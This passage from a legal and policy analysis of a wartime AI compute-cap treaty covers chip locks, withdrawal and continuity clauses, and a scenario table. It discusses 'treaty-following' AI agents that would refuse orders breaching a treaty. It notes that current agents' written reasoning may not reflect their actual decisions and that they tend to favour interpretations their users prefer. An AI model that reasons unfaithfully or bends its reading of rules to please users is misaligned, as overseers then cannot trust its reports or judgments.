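A determined state could probably defeat the locks, since it has the chips, the engineers and a strong motive. If it owned 100,000 H100s, it could reach the cap in about 12 days by unlocking 1% of them. It would probably start unlocking chips before the war, or stockpile chips without locks. The Pentagon would not let Anthropic hold a veto over the military, and it would hardly accept one held by foreign governments.

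Moving data centres abroad would leave the host country supplying computing power to a belligerent, which carries legal risks under neutrality law. The site might also become a target.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes building the commitment into governments' AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Such an agent would obey its government unless an order breached a named treaty. Before acting, it would find and interpret the relevant terms, estimate the risk of a breach, and refuse if the risk was too high. For example, an agent running a data centre could refuse to start a training run above the cap.

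This is attractive because states could accept less intrusive inspections. The article also argues that ordinary agents would make violations easier, since they are less likely than human staff to refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press. As agents take over more government work, this check on violations will weaken unless something else provides it.

*Treaty-Following AI* concedes that present agents are too unreliable for this. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and agents tend to favour interpretations their users prefer. If a government insisted that it was acting in self-defence, its agent might read the safe harbour far too broadly. States would also have to verify that each other's agents kept their agreed instructions, and a ministry could give the forbidden work to another department's agents. The article leaves open how such treaties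 should handle withdrawal and derogation, the terms that matter most in war.

Removing a treaty-following agent would be much easier than unlocking a chip, because engineers could load a different model or start the run themselves. These agents look more useful for duties that no one badly wants to break, such as updating the register and sending accident warnings. They could keep doing this while officials were busy with the war.

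### Strict duties and reluctant states

Every clause that binds a state more tightly in war gives it another reason to stay out of the treaty. The United States, Russia and China accepted delayed withdrawal in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they have not joined the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear prohibition treaties, which have a similar rule. Finke also argues that a treaty is more likely to be broken if it leaves governments too little freedom. But flexible terms can fail quickly too, as the 1936 naval limits did within a month of the outbreak of war.

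Flexible terms would let the treaty work for more years, because peace between the great powers has lasted far longer than their wars, and an agreement without the United States or China would achieve little in peace or war. But a model trained during a short war can outlast it, so one lapse could undo much of what the peaceful years had gained. This is a reason to make the cap strict while leaving almost all the other terms flexible.

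If a major power still refused, negotiators should give up the rule that delays withdrawal until a war ends before they give up the clause that keeps the treaty in force during war. The cap would then apply in all circumstances but allow ordinary withdrawal, terms the United States, Russia and China have already accepted for biological and chemical weapons. With 12 months' notice and no right to suspend, the cap would still cover a war that lasted less than a year, but not a long war, in which a larger model would be most useful.

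A fixed term might also make strict duties easier to accept, because a government may agree to limits for five years that it would never accept permanently. Finke suggests that an agreement should end after five years unless the parties agree on how to relax the limits or extend it for two more. The treaty would need a rule that it cannot expire during a war between its parties, or a belligerent could wait for the end date.

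Drafters could also have the continuity clause take effect only once both the United States and China have accepted it, so that neither has to bind itself first. But the clause might then never take effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later it still has not.

### The three scenarios with and without the clauses

| Scenario and question | Model agreement as it stands | With the sample clauses | What could still go wrong |
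|---|---|---|---|
| A: May either enemy exceed the cap? | Unclear between them, but both probably still owe it to the parties at peace | No | One side cheats in secret |
| A: One enemy provably breaks the cap. May the other follow? | Yes, and so may every other party | Only if the council authorises it | The vote comes too late |
| A: Must they admit inspectors? | Probably not enemy nationals; arguable for neutrals | Yes, neutral nationals | The host refuses |
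| A: May one of them leave? | Yes, after 12 months | Not until six months after the fighting ends | It leaves before the war |
| B: May the victim exceed the cap? | Arguably, if its defence requires it | Only if the council authorises it | The victim goes ahead anyway |
| B: May the victim hide its chips? | Probably | Yes, at once, if it reports this | Some chips never return to the register |
| C: May companies in a party at peace sell chips to a belligerent? | Usually, but terms that favour members invite complaints | Yes, if the buyer registers them, on equal terms for both sides | The buyer diverts them to a secret site |
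| C: May a party at peace run an army's AI? | Probably not in a state-owned data centre; private companies usually may | The same, since neutrality law still applies | The enemy attacks the data centre |
| A and B: What happens after the war? | Case by case, with no duty to delete models | Duties resume after 30 days, and belligerents delete forbidden models | Copies survive |

The clauses change the legal position most for the victim in scenario B, which loses a plausible claim of self-defence and gets a council vote instead. The victim is also the party most likely to disobey, because it may be fighting for survival against a state that never accepted the cap. If the council refused, the other parties would have to decide whether to punish a country under attack, which few governments have wanted to do in Ukraine's case.

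In scenario A the clauses are more likely to affect conduct. The two governments could no longer tell their allies that the law was unclear, and each would know that inspectors were due back after the war. That might be enough to restrain them if their generals doubted that a larger model would be ready in time to help.
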